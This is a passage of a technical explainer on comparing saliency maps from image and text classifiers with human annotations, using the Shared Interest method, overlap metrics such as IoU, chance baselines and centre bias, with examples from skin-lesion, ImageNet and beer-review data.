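# Comparing saliency maps with human-annotated evidence to judge whether a model reasons like people

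## Saliency maps, human annotations and the reason for comparing them

A saliency map marks the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a review, that mattered to a machine-learning model's output. A human annotation marks the parts of the same input that a person takes as evidence for the right answer. Researchers compare the two to find out whether the model relies on the evidence people would use or on something else in the data that happens to correlate with the label.

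A classifier can correctly label a close-up photograph of a mole as "benign" for a reason unrelated to the mole. For example, it may rely on an elliptical coloured patch, visible near the edge of the photograph, that someone placed on the skin when taking the picture. This could easily happen with images from the widely used archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 19,298 benign and 2,506 malignant images from the archive. They found patches in 8,973 of the benign images, about 46%, and in none of the malignant ones. The link between patch and label is a spurious correlation, because a patch predicts the label in this dataset but is no evidence about the mole and may fail as a predictor elsewhere.

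To test whether a standard image network had learned this, Nauta and colleagues trained one and then edited its test photographs. They painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images and pasted patches into malignant ones. The network based its benign outputs partly on the patches, and it misdiagnosed significantly more malignant lesions when patches were added. *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* cites a dermatology study in which another artifact, skin markings, had the opposite effect, raising a network's melanoma scores for harmless moles. *DermArtifactDB* labels seven categories of artifact in public images of this kind, including hair, gel bubbles and ruler markings.

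Editing the photographs gives strong evidence, but an analyst has to suspect the patch first. A saliency map can be computed without that suspicion because it scores every pixel, and if the patch mattered, its pixels should score high.

### Five definitions of importance

A saliency method takes a model, one input and one target output, such as the label "benign", and returns a number for each feature of the input. The maps for "benign" and "malignant" can differ on the same photograph. The meaning of the numbers depends on the method. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) reviewed 25 papers that introduce such methods and describe them all as abstractions that keep some information about the model and discard the rest. They also interviewed eight people who had used saliency methods in their work, all of whom had chosen a method because it was popular.

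Five methods recur in the research that compares saliency maps with human annotations. The earliest, now usually called Vanilla Gradients, comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper starts from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but close to any given image its score behaves almost like a linear function. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to each pixel, and one backward pass computes them all. A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and the method keeps the largest in absolute value. The map therefore measures importance as sensitivity, and a small change to a bright pixel would change the "benign" score a lot. Because the method drops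 the sign, the map does not show whether the score would rise or fall.

Sensitivity at one point can miss how the score got there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a tiny network with a single input x, whose output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the curve is flat. The derivative is zero, and Vanilla Gradients gives no importance to the only input there is, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, typically a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the derivative along the way and multiplies by the distance that the feature has travelled:

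IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average derivative, ½, by the distance, 2, gives the input a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

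Importance is now a share of the difference between the model's outputs for the image and for the baseline, so it depends on which baseline is chosen. With a black baseline, a black pixel has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so it scores zero however the model uses it. *Saliency Cards* gives the example of X-rays, where black pixels can indicate a fracture but the usual black baseline would mark them as unimportant. The darkest part of a mole can be underrated for the same reason.

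*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes its measurements inside a convolutional network instead of at the pixels. A convolutional network is an image model that applies many small pattern detectors across the whole picture. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern occurs at each place. The method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages these gradients to get one weight for that map. It then adds the maps together using their weights and sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence for the class remains. The result is coarse. For VGG-16 it is a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in the usual 224-pixel image. A Grad-CAM map can show whether the evidence came from a patch in the corner or a mole in the middle,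 but it is a poor guide to which part of the mole's border mattered.

All three methods need the gradients of the model. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only its outputs. For an image it works like this:

1. Divide the image into super-pixels, contiguous regions of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of super-pixels greyed out, and run the model on every copy.
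3. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the output from which super-pixels are present. Copies close to the original count for more, and only a limited number of super-pixels may have a weight.

The weights are the importance scores. For text, words take the place of super-pixels. LIME measures how much a region contributes, on average, to a simple model that imitates the original near one input. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different maps. LIME also cannot explain some behaviour at all. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that when a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no super-pixel accounts for the label.

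The last of the five methods looks for a set of features instead of scoring each one. A sufficient input subset (SIS), as Carter, Mueller and colleagues define it in *What made you do this?* (2018), is a minimal group of features that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked, usually by replacing each masked feature with its average value in the data. Searching for the smallest such group is infeasible, so the procedure works backwards. It masks the feature whose loss lowers the output least, then repeats this with the remaining features until all are masked. It then restores features, starting with the last one masked, until the output passes the threshold again. Removing any single feature from the resulting set would drop the output below the threshold, but there might be a smaller sufficient set that the procedure never tried. Next it masks the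 whole set and searches the remaining features for another. In one beer review that a model had scored as positive about aroma, Carter and colleagues found three separate sets of words, each sufficient alone. The method returns nothing when the model would give the same output to the average input, as might happen with a lesion classifier that defaults to "benign".

The definitions can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that the "benign" score is the larger of the evidence from the patch (0.95) and from the mole (0.90), and that masking either one sets its evidence to 0.

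- Vanilla Gradients puts all the importance on the patch, because a slight change to the mole leaves the larger number where it was.
- Integrated Gradients does the same, since the patch stays ahead all the way up from zero.
- LIME gives the two regions similar weights, 0.50 and 0.45 if every combination of masked regions counts equally, because each region makes a large difference once the other is gone.
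- SIS with a threshold of 0.85 returns the patch as one sufficient set and the mole as a second.

Grad-CAM's map would depend on the network's architecture, which the score alone does not determine. None of these results is an error, but if an analyst lays them over an outline of the mole, the gradient maps miss it entirely, LIME's map half matches it, and SIS yields one miss and one hit, all for the same model and photograph.

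### What people mark

The outline of the mole is a segmentation, an annotation that follows the border of an object pixel by pixel. ISIC supplies segmentations with some of its lesion images. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object. It takes less work to draw but is less precise, because it also includes background, such as the carpet between a dog's legs. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs and a standard benchmark for image classifiers, has boxes for only some of its images.

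For text, the equivalent is a rationale, the words or sentences that someone has marked as evidence for a label. The BeerAdvocate dataset contains beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, aroma, palate and taste, and annotators marked the sentences about each aspect. If a model predicts the aroma rating, the sentences marked for aroma are the human evidence.

Users can also make annotations on the spot. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) presents an interface where a user brushes over any region of a photograph, such as a dog's snout, and sees the classes whose saliency maps best match that region. People can draw attention maps by shading the places they would look at to decide, and an eye tracker can record their gaze while they decide. Drawn maps and gaze records can give some places more weight than others, and they concern how a person decides. A box or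 segmentation shows only where the labelled object is, and people may have chosen the label for other reasons.

Annotators can also mark what should not count as evidence. In *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026) created masks for the main kinds of artifact in the ISIC 2019 dataset, whose images contain hair, surgical ink and ruler scales, among other things. The masks are meant for training better melanoma detectors, but they would also let an analyst check directly how much of a saliency map falls on ink or hair. An outline of the lesion doesn't allow this check because it doesn't distinguish artifacts from healthy skin outside the lesion.

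### From one map to a whole dataset

Researchers compared saliency maps with human-drawn boxes well before *Shared Interest*, but mostly to test the maps. Simonyan and colleagues entered theirs in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where the task is to draw a box around the object, and Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM on the same kind of task. Sundararajan and colleagues considered evaluating their method, Integrated Gradients, by how much of a map falls inside a human-drawn box, but decided against it because context can legitimately contribute to a prediction. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, their method also highlighted the leaf. They also found no empirical test that could separate errors in the saliency method from errors in the model. That problem applies equally when researchers assume the map is accurate and use the comparison to judge the model.

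*Shared Interest* compares saliency maps with human annotations so that analysts can study a model's behaviour across many examples. A saliency map explains only one output, though sometimes that is enough to reveal a problem. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. A single LIME explanation showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. But a single explanation cannot show how often this happens. An analyst with thousands of images usually cannot look at every map and has to pick some. Boggust and colleagues worry that the sample will be ad hoc at best, and that at worst the analyst will cherry-pick maps that support a hunch. Heatmaps also come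 with no standard for reading them, so analysts must judge by eye whether the highlighted area "covers" a lesion.

Earlier work had already tried to go beyond single explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm that selects a few representative, non-overlapping explanations for a person to read. Carter and colleagues grouped similar sufficient subsets across many inputs. These approaches organise explanations by their content and leave a person to decide which are worrying. *Shared Interest* uses human judgement from the start, in the form of annotations. For each input, it measures how much the salient features overlap with the annotated ones. The analyst can then sort the entire dataset by that measure, which puts the photographs where the model seems to have ignored the lesion at one end. However, somebody must annotate the data. Research datasets sometimes come with annotations,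 but data from real use rarely does.

MIT News reports in *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?* that Angie Boggust began the project during a summer internship at IBM under Hendrik Strobelt, and continued it at MIT with her adviser Arvind Satyanarayan and with Benjamin Hoover of IBM. *Shared Interest: Human Annotations vs. AI Saliency* (2020), a demonstration at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, offered metrics for ranking images by how well the explanation region matched the location of the object, and tried them on an image classifier and a melanoma model. *Shared Interest: Large-Scale Visual Analysis of Model Behavior by Measuring Human-AI Alignment* (2021), a workshop version at ICML, another machine-learning conference, added eight recurring patterns of model behaviour and work with users. The full paper came out in 2022 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer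 interaction, with experiments on images and text.

The 2021 abstract described the method as comparing saliency with human-annotated ground truths. In 2022, nearly the same sentence described it as comparing "model reasoning (via saliency) to human reasoning (via ground truth annotations)". Both versions compute the overlap between two sets of features. Reading that overlap as a comparison of reasoning requires accepting the map as a stand-in for what the model did and the annotation as a stand-in for what a person would do.

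### Faithfulness and plausibility

A saliency map shows what the model did only to the extent that it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They complain that many papers conflate the two.

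An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an added component, trained on justifications that people wrote, that writes a sentence justifying each prediction. These sentences sound plausible because they imitate people's, but they may not reflect what the model computed. Conversely, if the lesion classifier outputs "benign" because of the coloured patch, a map that highlights the patch and not the mole is faithful, but no dermatologist would accept the patch as a reason. *Saliency Cards* points out that such a map would score poorly on agreement with the annotation because it is accurate. Agreement is therefore a fair test of a saliency method only where researchers already know that the model relies on the annotated features.

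Jacovi and Goldberg go further and would exclude human judgement from the evaluation of faithfulness altogether. People cannot recognise a faithful explanation on sight, since anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Human labels also bring in expectations of what the model should do, which again favours the plausible explanation. Because every explanation simplifies and so loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to establish degrees of faithfulness and say when a method is faithful enough to be useful, rather than require perfection.

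By these definitions, the overlap between a saliency map and an annotation measures plausibility. It is evidence about the model only to the extent that the map is faithful, which overlap scores don't measure. Boggust and colleagues treat the accuracy of saliency methods as a separate research problem and list it among their limitations. Boggust told MIT News that the technique is only as good as the saliency methods it is based on. An analyst has a reason to investigate when the map and annotation disagree, and may find that the classifier was using a patch or that the map is wrong, but agreement gives no such reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction. They suggest that this may be the worst case. A dermatologist would be in much the same position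 if the map outlined the mole while the classifier was using the patch.

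## Measuring how far a saliency map and an annotation overlap

Every pixel in an image is either inside or outside the outline of a mole, but most saliency maps give each pixel a score on a continuous scale. Boggust and colleagues therefore reduce the map to the features that count as important before measuring overlap. This step, called discretization, produces the saliency set, S. The features that a person marked form the annotation set, G. SIS doesn't need discretization because it already returns a set.

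### Turning scores into a set

The simplest rules use only the scores. For Vanilla Gradients maps of ImageNet photographs, Boggust and colleagues keep every pixel whose score is more than one standard deviation above the mean of its map. The size of S then varies from image to image, but it can never exceed half the pixels, even if the model used evidence from three quarters of the photograph. This limit follows from Cantelli's inequality, by which at most half of any collection of numbers can lie a full standard deviation above the mean, and at most a fifth can lie two standard deviations above it.

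For LIME, Boggust and colleagues keep the five super-pixels that contribute most to the model's output. This fixes the number of regions but not their area, since super-pixels differ in size. If a classifier relied on a single coloured patch, S would still include four other super-pixels along with the patch, as long as LIME gave them positive weight. Boggust and colleagues chose this rule partly to show that even a naive cutoff can be useful.

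A third kind of rule uses the model's predictions to decide how many words to include in S. For the beer reviews, Boggust and colleagues reuse the networks and Integrated Gradients maps of Carter and colleagues. Words enter S one at a time, highest score first, until the network reaches its original prediction from those words alone. Boggust and colleagues describe the stopping point as 85% confidence. The networks predict a rating between 0 and 1, so in Carter and colleagues' experiments on positive reviews, the selected words must produce a rating of at least 0.85 with all other words masked.

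The choice of rule can change S a great deal. Carter and colleagues also cut the Integrated Gradients and LIME rankings to the length of the SIS for the same review. These short sets often fell far below the 0.85 mark, too low to support the prediction. Sets allowed to grow until they passed the mark were much longer than the SIS and included many more unimportant words. The same ranking can therefore produce a short set and a long one that overlap differently with the sentences annotators marked.

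### Three overlap scores

Once both sets exist, the overlap is a matter of counting. Write |S| for the number of features in S, S ∩ G for the features in both sets, and S ∪ G for the features in at least one. Boggust and colleagues compute three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Intersection over union: IoU = |S ∩ G| / |S ∪ G|
- Ground Truth Coverage: GTC = |S ∩ G| / |G|
- Saliency Coverage: SC = |S ∩ G| / |S|

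For the mole, GTC is the share of the mole that the map marks (recall), and SC is the share of the marked region that is mole (precision). IoU is the strictest of the three and equals 1 only when the marked region matches the mole exactly.

The scores are not independent. Adding |S| and |G| counts the shared features twice, so |S ∪ G| = |S| + |G| − |S ∩ G|. If the sets overlap at all, dividing both sides by |S ∩ G| gives

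1/IoU = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1

Any two of the scores therefore determine the third. If a map covers half the mole and half of the map lies on the mole, then 1/IoU = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the IoU is 0.33. The equation also implies that IoU can never exceed either of the other two scores.

Suppose a photograph is divided into a 10 by 10 grid and the mole covers 40 of the 100 cells. The table shows how four possible saliency sets score against those 40 cells. The last two columns give the expected scores for a random set of the same size.

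| Saliency set | Cells in S | Cells in both | IoU | GTC | SC | GTC by chance | SC by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 40 | 36 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Small part of the mole | 8 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Nearly the whole image | 90 | 40 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Coloured patch only | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

IoU alone does not distinguish a map that marks too little from one that marks too much. A set of 18 cells, all on the mole, has an IoU of 0.45, almost the same as the 90-cell set that covers nearly the whole image. GTC and SC do distinguish them, since the 18-cell set has a GTC of 0.45 and an SC of 1.00, and the 90-cell set has roughly the reverse. Boggust and colleagues define their eight categories of model behaviour by combinations of these scores and whether the model's output was correct.

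### What a random map would score

The chance columns give the expected scores when the cells of S are chosen at random from the N features in the input. Each chosen cell has a probability of |G|/N of lying on the mole, so the expected SC is |G|/N. Each cell of the mole has a probability of |S|/N of being in S, so the expected GTC is |S|/N.

The map that covers nearly the whole image has a perfect GTC of 1.00, but 90 random cells would be expected to cover 90% of the mole. Its SC of 0.44 is also close to the 0.40 expected by chance. Dividing either score by its chance level gives the same ratio, N|S ∩ G| / (|S||G|), which is 1.11 for this map, 2.25 for the close match, and 2.50 for the small part of the mole. The small part has the highest ratio because all of its cells lie on the mole, even though it has the lowest IoU of the three overlapping sets.

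A ratio of 1.11 is small, but it would be unusual if the marked cells were scattered at random, since 90 random cells would contain all 40 cells of the mole only about once in 230 tries. But real maps aren't scattered like this. A map that marks everything except the top row of the grid gets exactly these scores on any photograph where the mole covers 40 cells and doesn't reach the top row.

The chance level of SC depends only on how much of the image the annotation covers. A random map has an expected SC of 0.80 if the bounding box fills 80% of the photograph, and 0.05 if it fills 5%. Sorting a dataset by SC without correcting for this will therefore tend to put images with large objects near the top.

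### How size and thresholds move the scores

Rules that fix the size of S create the opposite problem for large objects. If the rule always keeps the 10 highest-scoring cells and the mole covers 40, neither IoU nor GTC can exceed 10/40, or 0.25, even when all 10 cells lie on the mole. For a mole of 10 cells, both scores could reach 1. In general, IoU cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one. Sorting photographs by IoU would push those with large moles towards the bottom, where the analyst expects to find photographs in which the model ignored the mole.

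Boggust and colleagues consider fixed-size rules acceptable when the annotations are all similar in size, as they may be in standardised medical images. Otherwise they prefer a cutoff based on the saliency values or the model's behaviour. They also try giving S as many features as G. This removes the limit and makes GTC and SC equal, but the annotation then determines the size of S, so that size no longer indicates how much of the image the model used.

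The strictness of a threshold matters as much as its type. For example, a classifier might use both the coloured patch and the mole, and its map might rank eight cells of the patch highest, followed by the 40 cells of the mole. A strict threshold that keeps eight cells gives zero on all three scores. For the same model and map, a looser threshold that keeps 48 cells gives a GTC of 1.00 and an SC and IoU of 0.83.

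In their appendix, Boggust and colleagues find that stricter thresholds raise SC and lower GTC and IoU across a set of vehicle photographs. They expect this pattern if the annotated features are also the most salient. The fall in GTC doesn't depend on that assumption, because removing features from S can never add to the overlap. SC and IoU depend on which features are removed. Removing an unannotated feature raises IoU, and removing an annotated one lowers it. If a map ranked all 40 cells of the mole above everything else, its IoU would climb from 0.44 at 90 cells to 1.00 at 40, then fall to 0.20 at 8. Since IoU fell for the vehicles, the stricter thresholds must have removed many annotated pixels as well as unannotated ones.

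Boggust and colleagues call their method robust to the choice of discretization rule. This is fair for the patterns of model behaviour, which they find are the same under several rules, but the scores change. They advise comparing scores only within a single rule, and choosing what counts as "high" or "low" from that rule's distribution of scores.

Ignoring this may have distorted comparisons in object localisation, where many systems draw boxes by thresholding a saliency map from a classifier trained only on image labels. Choe, Oh and Shim (2020) argue that the progress reported between 2016 and 2019 may be overstated, partly because researchers applied a fixed threshold, usually 0.2, to every method, and partly because some methods had more help from annotated validation images. When they gave each method its own best threshold and the same number of validation images, class activation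 mapping (CAM), a 2016 forerunner of Grad-CAM, was still the best.

The best threshold can differ widely between saliency methods. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) kept the pixels above some multiple of a map's mean and tuned the multiple separately for each method. The best multiple was 5 for Vanilla Gradients and 1 for CAM, so a threshold chosen to suit one would have put the other at a disadvantage.

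### When the map marks a part and the mask covers the whole

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a map can score poorly because the model needs only part of the object. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 computer-vision workshop paper, Somani and Prasad argued that saliency maps mark the features that decide a classification, while a segmentation covers the whole object. A map for "aeroplane" may highlight the wings and leave out the body. A map that marks only a bird's belly can be faithful to the classifier and still have a low GTC and IoU.

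Somani and Prasad measured coverage (the same as GTC) and spill (1 − SC). On Pascal VOC, a standard collection of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60% of the object on average. SHAP (which divides the model's output among the features using a scheme from game theory) and LIME often had 30% or more of their marked area outside the object. The object outlines came from SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, not from people.

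They also compared the maps with human-drawn masks, using a single image classifier. On Pascal VOC, the average IoU was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.55 for Integrated Gradients, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for a version of SHAP. Grad-CAM's IoU is higher than its coverage (GTC) of 50 to 60%, which would be impossible if both were computed from the same saliency sets and masks and averaged in the same way. The change from SAM2's outlines to human masks may explain the gap, or the thresholds may have differed.

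The spread between methods matters more for anyone judging a model. Replacing Grad-CAM with SHAP would lower the same classifier's agreement with people from 0.70 to 0.40. Somani and Prasad also report that the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME maps of the same photograph was often below 0.4. Boggust and colleagues find that methods producing continuous regions, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than methods producing sparse dots, such as Vanilla Gradients. Scattered pixels can all lie on a mole and still leave most of it uncovered. Boggust and colleagues therefore compare only results that use the same saliency method and the same threshold rule.

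The annotation can also leave out text that the model needs for its prediction. Carter and colleagues gave their network only the sentences that annotators had marked for aroma and recorded how much the predicted rating changed. The change varied widely across reviews, and often the sentences weren't enough to preserve the positive prediction. The sufficient input subset (SIS) lay inside the marked sentences more often in reviews where those sentences did preserve the prediction (a correlation of 0.49). The low overlap in some reviews was therefore at least partly due to the network's reliance on other parts of the text, and not just to the choice of threshold.

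### Scores without a threshold

Zhang and colleagues introduced the Pointing Game, in which the researcher names a category of object that appears in the photograph and computes the saliency map for that category. The result is a hit if the map's highest point lies on an annotated object of the category and a miss otherwise, so the test requires neither a threshold nor full coverage. The accuracy for a category is the proportion of results that are hits, and the final score is the average accuracy over categories. Zhang and colleagues widened every object by 15 pixels to be fair to the coarsest maps in their comparison, which were 7 pixels along the shorter side.

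The pointing game doesn't penalise a map for marking an aeroplane's wings and omitting its body, but it ignores everything except the map's peak. The map that ranks eight patch cells just ahead of the mole scores a miss, as does a map that never marks the mole. A map with one bright pixel on the mole and weaker saliency spread over the rest of the photograph scores a hit.

A saliency map can point to an object accurately without covering much of it, as results from Zhang and colleagues' own method show. Excitation Backprop starts from an output such as "elephant" and passes probabilities back through the network's positive connections to find the parts that contributed. A contrastive version subtracts the map for "not elephant", which leaves only what is distinctive. On one network, the contrastive version raised the Pointing Game score on Pascal VOC from 79.3% to 85.1%. But it raised the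 error rate from 38.7% to 57.0% when the task was to draw a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 around the main object in ImageNet photographs. The contrastive maps usually marked only the most distinctive part of the object.

Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, replace the single point with the whole map. They add up the saliency scores inside the object's mask and divide by the total:

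Weighting Game score = Σ sᵢdᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the saliency of pixel i, and dᵢ is 1 if the pixel lies inside the mask and 0 otherwise. They first widen the mask by a few pixels because the outer edge of an object can also help identify it. If a map contained only zeros and ones, the score would be the same as SC, apart from this margin.

The score shows differences that the Pointing Game does not. The peak hit the target in a photograph of a zebra and in one of a person, but the share of saliency inside the mask was 61.6% for the zebra and only 14.7% for the person. In two other photographs, the peak narrowly missed a horse and a boat, although 64.6% of the saliency lay on the horse and 52.6% on the boat.

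Without a threshold, faint scores count too. Suppose a map gives a score of 1 to eight cells of the mole and 0.1 to the other 92 cells of the grid. A threshold of one standard deviation above the mean keeps only the eight cells, which gives an SC of 1.00. The Weighting Game score, ignoring the margin, is 11.2/17.2, or 0.65, because the faint scores outside the mole add up. Whether those faint scores are noise or weak evidence depends on the saliency method. The Weighting Game score also ignores how much of the mole the map covers, so a map with all its saliency on a single pixel of the mole would score 1.

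The Weighting Game also has a chance level, the score of a uniform map, which equals the share of the photograph that the widened mask covers. For Grad-CAM on a standard network, Raatikainen and Rahtu report an average score of 30.5% over all objects and 11.9% over objects that fill less than a tenth of the image. Since a uniform map would also score lower on small objects, the drop doesn't by itself show that Grad-CAM handles them worse. On another network, Grad-CAM scored lower than saliency spread at random.

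Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, avoid the problem of size by constructing their own test images. They join four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, two of the target class and two of other classes. They divide the positive saliency on the target photographs by all the positive saliency, which gives a precision score much like that of the Weighting Game. The target always fills half the mosaic, so a uniform map always scores 0.5. They also compute a score they call recall, which is the share of the saliency on the target photographs that is positive. Unlike GTC, this score requires a method that also gives negative scores, and it does not measure how much of an object the map covers.

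Mosaics mainly test saliency methods. Fresz and colleagues assume that the model can distinguish the classes and that the evidence for each class lies in its own photographs. They also check whether a score ranks saliency methods in the same order across images, since an inconsistent score is a poor basis for choosing a method. An analyst who wants to know whether a classifier uses the mole or the patch still needs an annotation of the original photograph.

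### Why the centre of the image needs its own baseline

The chance levels so far are calculated for a random map that is equally likely to mark any part of the photograph. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that always marks the middle can score above those levels without using any information about the model.

Zhang and colleagues measured this effect by pointing at the centre of every image, which scored 69.5% in the Pointing Game on Pascal VOC. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, scored 68.1% on one of their networks, which is worse than using no model. Vanilla Gradients reached 78.6% on the same network.

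They also scored a harder subset, where the target objects fill less than a quarter of the image and at least one object of another category is present. Pointing at the centre scored only 42.6% on this subset and Vanilla Gradients scored 59.8%, so the gap grew from 9 points to 17. On COCO, whose images often contain several kinds of object, pointing at the centre scored 27.7% overall. In their comparison of localisation methods, Choe and colleagues also include a smooth blob in the middle of the image as a baseline that requires no learning.

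People's gaze has the same bias, which matters when the annotation records where they looked. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, tested six models that predict where people will look in an image. Researchers call these saliency models too, but they don't explain a classifier's output. In one of her datasets, 2,993 American adults viewed 83 news images at home while a webcam recorded their gaze. The score was the probability that a map ranks a place where someone looked above a comparison place, so guessing gives 0.5.

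Sirotkina first drew the comparison points evenly from the whole image. A map that marked only the centre scored 0.715, higher than all six models, the best of which scored 0.692. A map made from other viewers' gaze on the same image scored only 0.735. Sirotkina then kept the same maps and gaze data but drew the comparison points from where people had looked in the other images, which removes the advantage of marking the centre. The centre map fell to 0.502, below all six models, which scored between 0.513 and 0.543.

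An analyst can apply a similar correction to IoU, GTC or SC by scoring each saliency map against annotations from other photographs in the dataset. If the map overlaps its own photograph's annotation no better than it overlaps the others, the score reflects where objects usually appear. This test works only if the objects' positions vary. If every mole in a dataset covered the same 40 central cells, the annotations would all be the same, and the analyst could not use a high score to tell a map that follows the mole from one that marks the middle of every photograph.

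## The eight Shared Interest categories, from human-aligned to distracted

The three overlap scores record where a saliency set lies relative to an annotation, whatever the model predicted. A map that outlines a mole exactly gets an IoU of 1 whether the classifier answered "benign" or "malignant". To separate these cases, Boggust and colleagues combine the scores with the correctness of the prediction. They describe four patterns of overlap and give each pattern one name for correct predictions and another for incorrect ones:

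| Overlap of S and G | Correct prediction | Incorrect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |

Boggust and colleagues take their image examples from a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, applied to ImageNet photographs of vehicles and dogs. G is the bounding box around the labelled object, and S is LIME's top five super-pixels for the predicted class. The text examples are beer reviews with annotated aroma sentences, and S comes from Integrated Gradients. A predicted rating almost never equals the reviewer's, so they count it as correct if it is within 0.05 of the reviewer's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, where half a star is 0.1.

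### Human aligned and confuser

In the image example of a human-aligned prediction, almost every pixel in the box around a trailer truck belongs to S, and the network predicts "trailer truck". In the beer example, the network uses almost every word about the aroma and correctly predicts a rating of 0.9. Boggust and colleagues would like every prediction to fall into this category. It needs the least checking, but an analyst could mask the truck in a few of these photographs and run the network again. If the network still predicted "trailer truck", either the map would be wrong or the background would contain enough evidence by itself.

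A confuser has the same high overlap, but the prediction is wrong. One photograph has the label "moped" and a box that closely matches S, yet the network predicts "motor scooter". Boggust and colleagues treat this as an ambiguous label, a known problem in ImageNet. In one beer review, the network uses nearly all the aroma words, which are positive, and predicts a strongly positive rating, but the reviewer gave the aroma only 0.6. The analyst should therefore check the label first. The label is harder to blame in a photograph of a truck ploughing snow, which is labelled "snowplow" but which the network classifies as "pickup". Here the analyst could compare the maps for the two classes to see whether the plough influenced the prediction.

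### Sufficient and insufficient subset

The network correctly labels a photograph of a tractor, and LIME gives the most importance to the tyre. The annotated box covers the whole tractor, so SC is high and GTC is low. In a beer review, the words "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla" account for a strongly positive prediction. Boggust and colleagues suggest that in such cases the annotation may include more than the task requires, such as the words "the" and "of" in a sentence about aroma, or the network may rely on a part that won't always identify the object. An analyst can investigate by checking how the network labels tractors with hidden tyres and other vehicles with similar tyres.

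GTC and SC weight all parts of an object equally, so a map that marks a dog's face scores the same as one that marks an equal area of its flank. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked people whether saliency maps fitted an object and gave them three criteria. The first two, whether the map covers the object and whether it stays within it, resemble GTC and SC. The third is whether the map covers the object's most characteristic parts. An analyst could apply this criterion by eye to the photographs in the two subset categories, where it matters most.

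For an insufficient subset, Boggust and colleagues show two whippets sitting in a shopping cart. The label is "shopping cart", the network predicts "whippet", and LIME marks the dogs' faces, which count as annotated features only because they lie inside the cart's bounding box. The faces are good evidence for a different object, not an insufficient part of the cart as the category's name suggests. If the annotation traced the cart and left out the dogs, SC would drop to about zero and the same prediction would become a distractor. An analyst who finds many insufficient subsets in a dataset annotated with boxes should first check what else the boxes contain.

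Other examples fit the name better. In one photograph, the network wrongly predicts "dalmatian" from a small region of black and white spots. In one review, it relies on the words "vague" and "odor" and predicts an aroma rating of 0.3, but the reviewer gave 0.6. The same sentence mentions "caramel malt" and "noble hops", which probably raised the reviewer's rating but aren't in S. The analyst could mask "vague" to see how far the predicted rating rises.

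### Sufficient context and distractor

The network correctly predicts "snowmobile" for a photograph in which the region most important to the prediction is a helmet. Boggust and colleagues note that helmets and snowmobiles often occur together, but that a model relying on this would not be robust. They suggest checking more photographs of both to make sure the prediction doesn't depend rigidly on the helmet. The most informative photographs would show snowmobiles without riders, or helmets without snowmobiles. In a beer review, the word "zilch" is important to a correct aroma prediction, although the reviewer was writing about taste. This suggests that ratings for different aspects of a beer correlate and that the network has learned to use one to predict another.

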